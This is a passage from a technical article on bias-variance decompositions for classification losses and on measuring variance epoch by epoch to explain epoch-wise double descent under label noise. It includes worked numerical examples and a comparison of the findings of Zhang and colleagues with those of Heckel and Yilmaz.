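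If one network changes its answer from B to A, the vote goes to A. The error falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, but the bias drops from 1 to 0. The variance stays at 0.5, but it now adds to the error instead of reducing it. When a vote is nearly tied, a small change in error can therefore come with a large change in the split.

For group B, where three of the five networks favour "cat", the three losses give these results:

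| Loss | Central prediction for "cat" | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.60 | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.594 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.659 | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.846 |
| Zero-one loss | "cat" | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The same networks have no bias at all under zero-one loss, while bias accounts for about half of their squared loss and cross-entropy.

With two classes, when the most common prediction is wrong, every prediction that differs from it is right, so $\beta$ is −1. With more classes, some of the differing predictions are also wrong, so disagreement reduces the error less. Domingos concludes that, other things being equal, classifiers tolerate variance less well as the number of classes grows.

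Symmetric label noise adds no zero-one bias to the copying network. The true class remains the most common label at any noise level below 100 per cent, so the vote is right and all of the error is variance, which is 0.18 at a noise level of 20 per cent. Asymmetric noise can make the vote wrong. If more than half of the cat pictures are labelled "dog", the network will usually classify a cat as a dog.

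Domingos also gives a formula for noisy test labels, in which the noise has its own multiplier. This multiplier can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes matches a wrong label. In the ten-class example with 20 per cent noise, an error of $e$ on correct labels becomes $0.18+0.8e$ on noisy ones.

### Which losses split cleanly

Several researchers had tried to find a zero-one split without a $\beta$. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (Kohavi and Wolpert, 1996) builds bias and variance from squares of the vote shares. For the ten networks these are 0.31 and 0.29, which add up to 0.6. They add up because zero-one loss is half the squared distance between two labels written as vectors of zeros and a single one, so this split is half of the squared-loss split. Its centre is the vector of vote shares, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which is not a class that any of the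 networks could have chosen. Domingos objects that even the best possible classifier can have a positive bias under these definitions, which is true for noisy test labels but not for correct ones.

Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, settles which losses can do better. A loss $\ell$ has a clean decomposition if, for all valid distributions of labels and predictions that are independent of each other,

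$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y,f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y,y^*)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\ell(y^*,f^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f^*,f)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $y^*$ minimises the noise term and $f^*$ minimises the variance term. The noise must not depend on the predictions, the variance must not depend on the labels, and the bias may depend on the labels and predictions only through the two centres. Both centres must belong to the same set of values as the labels and predictions, so a vector of vote shares cannot be the centre of a set of classes. If the loss is asymmetric, no other order of its arguments works.

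The theorem covers losses that are continuous, never negative, and zero only when label and prediction are equal. If such a loss has a clean decomposition, it must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of variables. Heskes calls these losses g-Bregman divergences. The only symmetric losses with a clean decomposition are squared distances, again up to a change of variables, so absolute error has no clean decomposition.

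The proof takes two predictions and shifts both slightly without moving their centre. The bias then stays the same, so the expected loss and the variance must change by equal amounts for every label. This is possible only if the part of the loss involving both label and prediction is an inner product of a function of the label and a function of the prediction. Given the other conditions, the loss must then be a g-Bregman divergence.

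The converse can fail when the predictions are probabilities that must sum to one. Some g-Bregman divergences then lose their clean decomposition, although KL divergence keeps it.

Heskes lists zero-one loss among the losses that have no clean bias-variance decomposition. As a function of predicted probabilities, it violates the theorem's continuity condition, because it jumps when the most probable class changes, and the condition on zeros, because it is zero for many different predictions. The theorem therefore does not apply to it directly, but a small example shows why no clean decomposition exists. Suppose 60 per cent of runs answer A and 40 per cent answer B. The error is 0.4 if A is correct and 0.6 if B is correct. In a clean decomposition the variance would be the same in both cases, so the bias would have to differ by 0.2, which is impossible because the bias is always 0 or 1.

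Other losses outside the theorem's conditions can still split. In two-class problems, a margin loss depends only on the product of the label, which is +1 or −1, and the network's score, which is a different kind of quantity. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (Wood, Mu and Brown, 2022) measures variance around the average score. It proves that, for smooth and strictly convex margin losses, this variance is independent of the label exactly when the slopes of the loss at $v$ and $-v$ add up to the same constant for every $v$. Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, meets this condition, but the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, a method for combining many simple classifiers, does not.

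### Reading a plot of zero-one bias and variance

Domingos's equation is still exact for every test image despite the impossibility result, but $\beta$ depends on the correct label and changes from image to image. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, handles this by separating the variance, which measures how much the predictions scatter, from the "variance effect", which is the change in error that the scatter causes. Under squared loss the two are equal. For the ten networks, the variance is 0.5 and the variance effect, $\beta$ times the variance, is −0.4. Across six data sets, James found a median correlation of 81.1 per cent between the two, so the variance is often a fair guide to its effect on the error, though no general rule guarantees this.

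Zhang and colleagues give the equation with $\beta$, but they plot the average bias and the average variance without it. The two curves therefore do not add up to the test error. Suppose a test set consists of the image above and a second image that eight of the ten networks classify correctly:

| | Bias | Variance | $\beta$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second image | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
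| Average | 0.5 | 0.35 | | 0.4 |

The plotted values would be 0.5 and 0.35, which add up to 0.85, more than twice the error of 0.4. Multiplying the average variance by the average $\beta$ before adding still gives the wrong total, 0.535. The sum of the two curves is never below the error, and it equals the error only if every image with a wrong vote has zero variance. The gap is small when few votes are wrong.

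Domingos avoids the problem by reporting two variance terms. The term for images with a right vote adds to the error, and the term for images with a wrong vote reduces it. The second term is already multiplied by the chance that a model that disagrees with the vote is right. In the example, the terms are 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 gives the correct error of 0.4. In experiments with decision trees of different depths on 30 data sets, the second term typically cancelled a large part of the first.

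The unweighted variance can therefore fall during training while the test error rises. If the ten networks' votes for the first image changed to two for A and eight for B, the variance would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 and the error would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

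## How can variance be measured at each epoch?

Variance is a property of a training procedure rather than a single network, so measuring it requires running the procedure several times. Researchers usually measure variance after training ends. The blog post *Epoch-wise bias-variance decomposition* applies the same definitions to the weights at any step of training, and the only extra step is saving each network's predictions after every epoch.

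### The procedure

1. Draw $K$ training sets of equal size. Decide whether to redraw the wrong labels and the initialisation as well.
2. Train one network on each set, with the same architecture, optimiser and number of epochs.
3. After every epoch, run all $K$ networks on the same test images and save the class probabilities.
4. For each epoch and test image, compute the central prediction for the chosen loss.
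5. Compute the loss of the central prediction against the correct label (bias), and the average loss between the central prediction and the $K$ networks (variance).
6. Average both numbers over the test set. This gives one point on each curve.

Training takes nearly all of the compute. On CIFAR-10, saving one network's predictions at each of 250 epochs means storing 25 million probabilities, or about 100 megabytes, and the same predictions can be used for all three losses.

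### Estimates from a few networks

With only a few networks, step 5 underestimates the variance, whichever loss is used. The central prediction in step 4 is by definition the one closest to these $K$ networks, so their average loss from it cannot exceed their average loss from the true centre, which would take infinitely many runs to find.

For squared loss the shortfall is known exactly. If the runs are independent, the estimate averages $(K-1)/K$ times the true variance, which is half of it for two networks and 80 per cent for five. The missing share, $1/K$ of the variance, turns up in the bias, because an average of $K$ networks still has some variance of its own. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing by $K-1$:

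$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|f_j-\hat f\|^2,\qquad \hat f=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j$$

They then subtract $\hat V$ from the average loss to get the squared bias. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) also obtains bias by subtraction, in a study of language models with separate random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. With the correction, two networks are enough for an unbiased variance estimate, equal to half the squared distance between their predictions.

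Yang and colleagues could not find an unbiased estimator for cross-entropy. To gauge the error in the one they used, they divided the training data into five parts, trained a network on each, and repeated this with up to four random divisions, pooling all the networks. As they added divisions, the estimated bias fell and the estimated variance rose, so estimates from a small pool are too high for bias and too low for variance. The general shape of their curves stayed the same.

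The error can be large. In the earlier example with two equally likely predictions, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the true variance under cross-entropy is 0.025. An estimate from two runs is zero when both give the same prediction, which happens half the time, and 0.025 otherwise, so it averages about 0.012.

Under zero-one loss, a vote among only a few networks can also pick the wrong centre. Suppose 60 per cent of all possible runs give the correct answer A for an image and 40 per cent answer B. The true bias is 0 and the true variance is 0.4. With five networks, B wins the vote 32 per cent of the time, so the estimated bias averages 0.32. The estimated variance averages 0.30, and multiplying it by 5/4 raises it only to 0.37. If B were the correct answer, the true bias would be 1, but the estimate would average 0.68. Zero-one estimates are therefore least reliable for images on which the runs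 nearly tie.

### Disjoint and overlapping training sets

Ideally, every network would train on its own set of 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in total, so experimenters have to divide or reuse them.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training sets | Disjoint parts of the data | Random halves, which overlap |
| CIFAR-10 images per network | 25,000 in the main experiment, 10,000 with label noise | 25,000 |
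| Networks per estimate | 6 in the main experiment (three divisions into halves), 5 with label noise | 5 |
| Wrong labels | Drawn separately for each training set | Drawn once, before sampling the halves |
| Variance formula | Divides by $K-1$ for squared loss | Divides by $K$ |
| Time of measurement | End of training, at many widths | Every epoch, for 250 epochs |

To check their squared-loss estimates, Yang and colleagues split the data into two portions and estimated bias and variance separately on each. Averaged over network widths, the two results differed by 0.6 per cent for bias and 3 per cent for variance. These differences are small for so few networks. The estimate for any one image is poor, but averaging over thousands of test images cancels much of the random error.

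This check only detects random error. It misses the distortion caused by small training sets, which affects both portions in the same way. Yang and colleagues found that training on fewer images raised both bias and variance, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their curves might look different with the full training set.

Using smaller training sets can also change when test error peaks. With batches of 128, an epoch on 25,000 images has 196 steps, compared with 391 for 50,000. Fitting 25,000 labels also requires less capacity than fitting 50,000. If test error peaks when a network can just fit its training set, as Nakkiran and colleagues propose, the peak should move when the set shrinks. A network whose test error peaks at epoch 60 on half the data may therefore peak at a different epoch on all of it.

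Bootstrapping keeps the training set at full size by drawing 50,000 images with replacement from the original 50,000. Neal and colleagues trained on 50 such samples for each network size. But a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the original images, some of them repeated, so a mislabelled image drawn twice counts twice in training. Two bootstrap samples also overlap more than two random halves do.

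Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, tested this method under cross-entropy. They divided CIFAR-10 into 50 sets of 1,000 images, or 20 sets of 2,500, to compare estimates from a single set with the values from many independent sets. Bootstrapping came closer to the true values than changing only the seed on one training set, but both underestimated variance and overestimated bias. Their version also resamples each bootstrap sample to estimate a correction, so $B$ samples require about $B^2$ further networks. In another experiment, with disjoint parts of CIFAR-100, the estimates began to settle only with ten or more parts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used five.

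### How shared wrong labels hide variance

Zhang and colleagues shuffled 20 per cent of the labels before drawing five random halves of the data. Any two networks trained on the same mislabelled image are therefore given the same wrong label.

Each image has a 1/2 chance of being in a given half and a 1/4 chance of being in both of two halves, so any two halves of CIFAR-10 share about 12,500 images, half of each training set. If one shuffled label in ten is still correct by chance, the full set has about 9,000 wrong labels. Each half contains about 4,500 of them and shares about 2,250 with any other half. Across all five halves, about 81 per cent of the wrong labels appear in at least two, and 50 per cent appear in at least three, which is enough for a majority vote if the networks repeat them on similar test images.

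Shared labels make the networks' predictions correlated. Let $V$ be the true squared-loss variance, $B$ the squared bias, and $C$ the covariance between the predictions of two networks, summed over classes. Step 5, which divides by $K$, then gives on average

$$\text{measured variance}=\frac{K-1}{K}(V-C),\qquad \text{measured bias}=B+C+\frac{V-C}{K}$$

The sum is still $B+V$, so the total loss is correct, but some of the variance now counts as bias. Dividing by $K-1$ would correct the factor in front but leave $C$ unchanged.

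The copying predictor from the earlier example shows how large the effect can be. Each network copies the label of the training image most similar to the test image, and we assume that all the similar images belong to the same true class. Among the images in at least one of two networks' training sets, the most similar one has a (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 chance of being in both, so the networks copy the same image's label a third of the time. With ten classes and 20 per cent noise, $V$ is 0.324, and $C$ is a third of that, or 0.108.

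| Five copying networks | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.036 | 0.324 | 0.360 |
| Overlapping halves, dividing by $K-1$ and subtracting | 0.144 | 0.216 | 0.360 |
| Overlapping halves, dividing by $K$ | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.360 |

In the last row, the estimated bias is five times too high and exceeds the estimated variance, even though variance makes up 90 per cent of the loss. Other predictors would give different figures. For example, if a prediction depended equally on every training label, the correlation between two networks would be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

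Gupta and colleagues prove that the same shift from variance to bias occurs under every Bregman divergence, for any source of randomness that the runs share. This shift also limits how much Yang and colleagues can gain by pooling more random divisions for cross-entropy, because parts from different divisions overlap.

Real networks may be less correlated than copying predictors. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) compared pairs of networks that differed in everything, or only in data, initialisation or data order. Pairs trained on the same data disagreed only slightly less often than pairs trained on different data, and the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate of disagreement. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) also found disagreement close to the test error on shared data, and proved that the two are equal on average if the combined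 predictions of many runs are well calibrated, meaning neither too confident nor too cautious. Networks that have all memorised the same wrong labels may well be too confident about them, which would violate this condition. Training on shared data therefore probably does not hide most of the total variance, but these results do not show how much of the variance from labels it hides.

$C$ can change between epochs, which can distort a curve of variance over training. As training continues, networks that memorise more of the same wrong labels may agree more on new images, and the measured variance would then fall even if the true variance did not. Under squared loss the measured bias would rise to match, so it is worth checking both curves before attributing a late fall in measured variance to a fall in true variance.

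### Changing one source at a time

To find out where the variance comes from, an experimenter can redraw one source and hold the others fixed:

| Redraw | Hold fixed | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Images, initialisation, batch order | None on size: every network can use all 50,000 images |
| Initialisation and other training randomness | Images and their labels | None on size |
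| Images | Initialisation and the random numbers that decide the label errors | Disjoint sets must be smaller |

Redrawing only the labels, with the initialisation and images held fixed, gives the variance from labels. Each experiment should be repeated with several choices of whatever is held fixed, since one initialisation or set of images may be unusual.

The three results will generally add up to more than the total variance, because each includes the interactions of its source with the others. Jordan ran a similar experiment with separate seeds for the initialisation, the order of the data and the random changes to the images. After one epoch of training, varying a single seed gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 for all three,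 so it makes little sense at that point to ask what share of the variance each seed causes.

Like Kwok and colleagues, Jordan altered a single weight, multiplying it by 1.001 at the start of training. In short training runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of predictions, compared with about 8.5 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds. In long runs, the two rates were almost the same.

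Changing one label would probably have about the same effect as changing one weight. If so, redrawing all the wrong labels would produce considerable variance late in training because training is unstable, regardless of what the network learned from the labels. A useful control is to change a single label and measure the resulting variance. A more thorough remedy is to train several initialisations on each set of wrong labels and average their predictions before comparing the sets. This isolates the part of the variance from labels that does not depend on the initialisation, which is $V_L+V_{XL}$ in Adlam and Pennington's notation. If each average covers ten fresh initialisations, a tenth of the variance between initialisations trained on the same labels remains in the comparison and has to be subtracted.

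Training ten initialisations on each of ten sets of wrong labels would take 100 networks, as many as Neal and colleagues trained at each width. Estimating all seven terms of the symmetric split requires training every combination of image set, label errors and initialisation. Two choices of each need eight networks but give very rough estimates. Five of each need 125, which is 25 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used per curve, and the whole set has to be trained again for every width and noise level. With five disjoint image sets, each network would also train on only 10,000 images. The label-only experiment is therefore better for measuring the effect of wrong labels at full training size when few networks can be trained.

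## How do bias and variance move over the epochs?

At least two groups have measured bias and variance throughout training on noisy labels, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that variance eventually falls, while Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, report that it keeps rising. Both groups asked whether training longer affects bias and variance in the same way as widening the network. Yang and colleagues had found that as networks get wider, bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls, and that a large enough hump in the variance causes a peak in the test loss.

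### Variance under zero-one loss

Zhang and colleagues trained VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, and ResNets, which have shortcuts around some of the layers. They used VGG11 and ResNet18 on SVHN (photographs of digits from house numbers), VGG13 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and VGG16 and ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The number in each network's name is its number of layers. They shuffled 20 per cent of the training labels and trained with cross-entropy loss for 250 epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. For each pairing of network and data set, they trained five networks on random halves of the training images and compared their predictions on the test images after every epoch.

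The main analysis uses zero-one loss because double descent was much clearer in the test error than in the other losses. With this loss, bias is the share of test images on which the five networks' vote is wrong, and variance is the average share of networks that disagree with the vote.

Zhang and colleagues found that bias dropped rapidly at first and then settled at a low value. Variance started high, fell quickly, and then rose and fell again in a bell-shaped curve. It followed the test error so closely that even small jumps in one curve appeared in the other. They attribute the high initial variance to the network being close to guessing early in training, when tiny differences in its probabilities can change its answer, but they had no explanation for the late fall.

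The bias was "low" only compared with its starting value. Judging by the axes of the CIFAR-100 plots, all three curves stayed above 0.3, so the vote was wrong on more than 30 per cent of the test images at every epoch.

### Other optimisers and noise levels

The bell shape does not seem to depend on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which uses random batches and carries part of each step into the next) at 0.01 and 0.001. Counting the original setting, this makes 24 sets of curves across six pairings of network and data set. In one of them, VGG11 on SVHN with Adam at 0.001, training was unstable and the networks did badly for a long time at the start. From the experiments as a whole, they concluded that variance was the main contributor to double descent. However, all 24 used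 the same sampling scheme, so a flaw in that scheme could affect every result.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise level from zero to about 40 per cent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They reasoned that if variance is the main cause of double descent, it should change with the noise as the test error does. The noise affected both bias and variance, but variance was more sensitive and matched the test error better. With 10 per cent noise, the variance had a clear valley between epochs 20 and 50 (roughly steps 4,000 to 10,000, at 196 steps per epoch), while the valley in the bias was less obvious.

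The noise level did not seem to change the epoch at which test error reached its first minimum. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who expected more noise to make the data set more complex. The result does not contradict the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, which concerns the peak after that minimum. It would make sense if networks fit the correct labels first, as Kubo and colleagues observed, and if the number of wrong labels hardly affects how fast they do so. As far as the published results show, nobody has tested that explanation on these networks.

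### Squared loss and cross-entropy

For ResNet18 on all three data sets, Zhang and colleagues found that the other two losses, squared loss and cross-entropy, instead rose after the early-stopping point and barely showed double descent. They attribute this to the outputs moving towards 0 or 1 late in training, which increases the loss from each mistake even if the network makes no more of them.

They also plotted bias and variance for both losses, with the same six pairings as in the main experiment. The squared-loss plots run up to about 0.06 for CIFAR-10 and 0.010 for CIFAR-100. These values are so small that they must be averages over the classes, which makes the sums over classes about 0.6 and 1.0. A predictor that gives every class the same probability has a squared loss of 0.90 with ten classes and 0.99 with a hundred. The cross-entropy plots run up to about 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for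 CIFAR-100, while the uniform predictor has a cross-entropy of 2.30 and 4.61.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high initial variance mainly to the choice of zero-one loss. Probabilities close to a random guess are also close to each other, so the variance of the other two losses starts low.

The late part of the curves matters more for whether variance falls. Under squared loss and cross-entropy, bias and variance add up to the expected loss, so when that loss rises between two epochs, variance can fall only if bias rises by more than variance falls. The bell-shaped variance curve under zero-one loss is therefore no reason to expect one under squared loss.

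### What "variance dominates" can mean

Zhang and colleagues conclude that variance dominates epoch-wise double descent, and write in their abstract that variance contributes the most to the zero-one loss. The second claim is hard to interpret because zero-one bias and variance do not add up to the error.

The close match between the error and variance curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it follows from the definitions. On any image where the vote is right, the error and the variance are equal. If the vote is right on 90 per cent of the test images, the curves can differ only because of the remaining 10 per cent. A bad epoch for one of the five networks will usually raise both curves, which probably explains why they share even their small fluctuations.

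Variance and error can also rise together when variance reduces the error. Suppose all five networks classify an image correctly at one epoch, and later three of them switch to the same wrong class. The error on this image rises from 0 to 0.6 and the variance from 0 to 0.4. The bias rises from 0 to 1 because the majority vote is now wrong, and the variance lowers the error by 0.4 because the two networks that disagree with the vote are right. If this happened to 10 per cent of the test images, the plotted variance would rise by 0.04 and the test error by 0.06, but the whole increase in error would be due to bias.

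The best evidence that variance drives the second descent in these experiments is that bias stays nearly flat. The average error always equals the average bias plus the average variance effect (the change in error that disagreement causes), so subtracting the bias curve from the error curve gives the variance effect at every epoch. If the bias stays at 0.10 while the error rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.20, the variance effect rises from 0.06 to 0.15 and then falls to 0.10, which accounts for all the change in error. The match between variance and error adds little to this evidence.

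Zero-one bias is the test error of the majority vote, so a flat bias curve means that a vote of the five networks would show little double descent, although each network shows it clearly. At 10 per cent noise, the faint valley in the bias suggests that the vote would still show some double descent. Part of this may be variance, because five networks that share wrong labels cannot average all of their variance away.

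Variance therefore "dominates" in the sense that changes in disagreement between the networks account for most of the rise and fall in test error. Variance need not be the largest part of the error, and this description does not explain why the networks come to disagree less.

### Heckel and Yilmaz's measurement

Heckel and Yilmaz argue that the explanation for double descent in network size does not carry over to training time. They argue instead that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that the sum of these curves can have two descents. In an appendix, they check this against the bias and variance of a real network.

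Heckel and Yilmaz used the same kind of five-layer network as Nakkiran and colleagues, with four convolutional layers (in which each unit is connected to only a small patch of the layer's input) followed by a fully connected one. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random label noise until it converged, by which time it had fitted the training set and its test error had gone through double descent. They computed bias and variance by the method of Yang and colleagues, who train networks on separate parts of the data and draw wrong labels for each part independently. The appendix does not give the number of networks, the number of epochs or the loss. Yang and colleagues mostly use squared loss but also have a version of the method for cross-entropy.

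Heckel and Yilmaz describe the result in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, they write that variance increases with the number of epochs. They repeat this in the plot's caption and add that the bias has a shape like double descent. But in the text of the appendix, they write that the bias increases and the variance has the double-descent shape. If the appendix text is right, variance falls, rises and falls again, and the result does not conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues.

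The caption is much more likely to be right than the text. An untrained network normally gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, whatever the random seed, so its squared bias is about 0.90 and its variance is close to zero. Bias must be far lower by the time the network classifies most images correctly, so it cannot simply increase. Variance cannot begin with a large fall because it starts near zero. The same argument applies to cross-entropy, where bias starts at about 2.30. The text could be correct only if the plot left out early training, and even then a steadily rising bias would be odd in a network whose test error falls twice.

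On this reading, the average prediction gets worse in the middle of training and then recovers, while the individual networks keep spreading apart. Averaging their outputs would therefore not remove the double descent. The rise in bias is also hard to reconcile with Heckel and Yilmaz's own theory, because every bias term in their linear model falls throughout training, so the total bias cannot rise.

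### Can both results be right?

The two experiments differ in almost every respect except the noise level:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Heckel and Yilmaz |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG and ResNet, 11 to 34 layers | One convolutional network, 5 layers |
| Data | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Noise level | 20 per cent, with others for ResNet18 | 20 per cent |
| Loss used for the split | Zero-one; squared loss and cross-entropy as extras | Not stated; squared loss is likely |
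| Training sets | Five random halves, which overlap | Separate parts, if they followed Yang and colleagues fully |
| Wrong labels | The same for all networks | Drawn separately, on the same assumption |
| Optimiser | Adam and stochastic gradient descent | Not stated for the variance measurement |
| Training length | 250 epochs | Until convergence |
| Bias | Falls, then settles | Falls, rises, falls (caption) |
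| Variance | Falls, rises, falls | Rises (caption) |

The loss most likely explains the conflict, because the same networks can produce both results. The invented example below has two classes, of which "cat" is correct. At each of four stages in training, some networks favour "cat" and the rest favour the other class.

| Stage | Probability of "cat" in each group of networks | Test error | Zero-one bias | Zero-one variance | Squared bias | Squared-loss variance |
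|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.51 in 45%, 0.49 in 55% | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| First minimum | 0.7 in 80%, 0.4 in 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Peak | 0.8 in 60%, 0.3 in 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| End | 1.0 in 70%, 0.0 in 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

In the example, bias under zero-one loss falls and stays down, while variance starts high, drops, and then rises and falls with the test error, as in Zhang and colleagues' curves. Under squared loss, variance rises at every stage and bias falls, rises and falls again, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's caption. The expected squared loss falls from 0.50 to 0.29, then rises to 0.44 and 0.60, even though the test error falls at the end. Zhang and colleagues also saw this late rise. The loss rises at the end because the networks that are still wrong have become completely confident, although fewer are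 wrong than at the peak of the test error.

This shows that one variance can follow a bell-shaped curve while the other rises steadily, even with the same architecture and training. It does not prove that the real networks behaved this way.

The wrong labels shared in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may well have exaggerated the late fall in variance without creating it. They could make the measured variance fall and the measured bias rise late in training. But test error, which doesn't depend on how it is split into bias and variance, fell at the same time as the variance. If the fall in variance were purely an artefact, the true bias would have had to drop by just enough to offset the increase from shared labels and keep the measured bias flat. That could happen in one experiment, but it is hard to believe in all the pairings where Zhang and colleagues saw the pattern.

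Training length probably explains little. Heckel and Yilmaz trained for long enough to see the second descent in test error, so if variance fell along with the error, their plot should show it. The number of epochs still matters for comparing the timing of the curves. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, the test error of the narrower networks did not fall again even in 4,000 epochs, so whether 250 epochs is long depends on the network.

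The learning rate is harder to rule out. An example command in Yang and colleagues' code, *Rethink BiasVariance Tradeoff*, trains a ResNet34 for 500 epochs and lowers the learning rate after 200. Lowering the rate can change how much the networks differ from one another, and Heckel and Yilmaz do not say whether they lowered it when they measured variance. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern at every learning rate they tried, but all their tests used zero-one loss.

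Architecture could also contribute, since Heckel and Yilmaz's network has five layers and those in Zhang and colleagues' bias and variance experiments have at least 11. But Zhang and colleagues' plain VGG networks and ResNets gave similar curves, and a small convolutional network has more in common with a VGG than a VGG has with a ResNet. Both groups also saw double descent in the test error, so neither used a network too small to show it. The second descent could still differ in degree. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* reports that with wide networks and 10 per cent noise, the second descent is strong but ends above the first minimum, whereas with somewhat less noise the lowest error comes at the end of training. The balance of bias and variance may differ between these two cases.

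The evidence that variance falls late in training under zero-one loss is stronger than the evidence that it rises steadily under squared loss. The fall appears in many experiments with several architectures, data sets and optimisers, though one group ran them all. The evidence for the rise comes from one network, an unknown number of runs and a description that contradicts itself. Zhang and colleagues report that total squared loss rises, which is consistent with rising variance but does not confirm it, because bias could have caused the increase instead.

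### Later work

Recent work on noisy labels has tended to track quantities that need only one training run. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, and uses the first low point in this count to decide when to stop. The count can be zero while variance is high, because networks from separate training runs can all stop changing their predictions and still disagree with each other.

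Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, follow fully connected networks on handwritten digits through 89 training runs. They give each training image a complexity score, which is low if the network's prediction is either nearly uniform or nearly certain. One of their curves, $V$, shows the spread of these scores among images with the same training label. They call $V$ the variance, but it compares images within one network, whereas the variance in a bias–variance decomposition compares networks on one image. They had expected $V$ to peak while the networks were memorising wrong labels.

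Neither study is therefore enough to decide between the two accounts of variance. A direct test would take fairly little compute, because Heckel and Yilmaz's network is small. An experimenter could train ten copies of it on CIFAR-10, each with a new set of wrong labels, and save the predicted probabilities after every epoch. These predictions would give the curves for all three losses. If zero-one variance fell late in training while squared-loss variance kept rising, the choice of loss would be enough to explain the conflict. If both fell, Heckel and Yilmaz's result would need another explanation.

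## Why does the curve depend on the loss function?

Zero-one loss depends only on which class a network ranks first, while squared loss and cross-entropy also depend on how confident the network is. If networks become more confident without changing their predicted classes, the zero-one variance stays the same, but the other two variances change. This difference matters most at the start of training, when networks have almost no confidence, and near the end, when they may be overconfident.

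### Near-uniform outputs at the start

An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. If each probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the squared-loss variance is 10 × 0.01² = 0.001. For such small differences, the cross-entropy variance is roughly the squared-loss variance divided by twice the typical probability, or 0.001 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.005. Both variances are therefore tiny compared with the bias.

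Zero-one variance is large because even a slight lead decides which class a network predicts. If the runs amount to independent random guesses, each of the ten classes gets a tenth of the predictions, and 90 per cent of the networks disagree with any central prediction. Making the differences between runs ten times smaller would divide the squared-loss variance by a hundred but leave the zero-one variance at 0.90.

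An estimate from five networks is lower, because at least one of the five always agrees with the vote. Among five random guesses, the largest group that agrees has one member 30.2 per cent of the time, two members 61.2 per cent, three members 8.1 per cent, and four or five members 0.5 per cent. Its average size is 1.79, so the estimated variance averages 1 − 1.79/5 = 0.64. A single measurement can be far from this average. If each untrained network favours one class for nearly every image, the same five votes recur across the test set, and the estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.80.

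High variance at this stage does not add to the test error. Networks that guess at random are each wrong 90 per cent of the time, and so is their vote, which means the bias already equals the error. With many networks, disagreement raises the error by 0.9 on the tenth of images where the vote happens to be right and lowers it by 0.1 on the other nine tenths, so the two effects cancel.

Zhang and colleagues' networks were probably more accurate than chance by the first plotted epoch. In their main experiment, the axes for CIFAR-10 end at about 0.40, well below the 0.90 error of random guessing. Unless the plots cut off the top of the curves, the high initial variance comes from images on which two or more classes were still nearly tied.

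### Growing confidence at the end

Cross-entropy rewards a network for becoming more confident about labels it already fits. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the labelled class, the loss on one training image is

$$-\log p_y=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-(z_y-z_k)}\Big)$$

Once $z_y$ is the highest score, multiplying all the scores by a number above one makes every term in the sum smaller. A network that has fitted its whole training set, including the wrong labels, can therefore keep lowering its training loss without changing any predicted label. Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling the last layer in this way leaves the zero-one loss unchanged but changes the other two losses.

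The added confidence raises the loss on a misclassified test image. Suppose the first of two classes is correct and the predicted probabilities move from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.01, 0.99). Squared loss rises from 0.72 to 1.96, and cross-entropy rises from 0.92 to 4.61. If every run makes the same mistake, the whole increase is bias.

If the runs disagree, the increase can instead be variance. Take two networks that favour different classes, and let both become more confident:

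| Predictions of the two networks | Squared-loss variance | Cross-entropy variance | Zero-one variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
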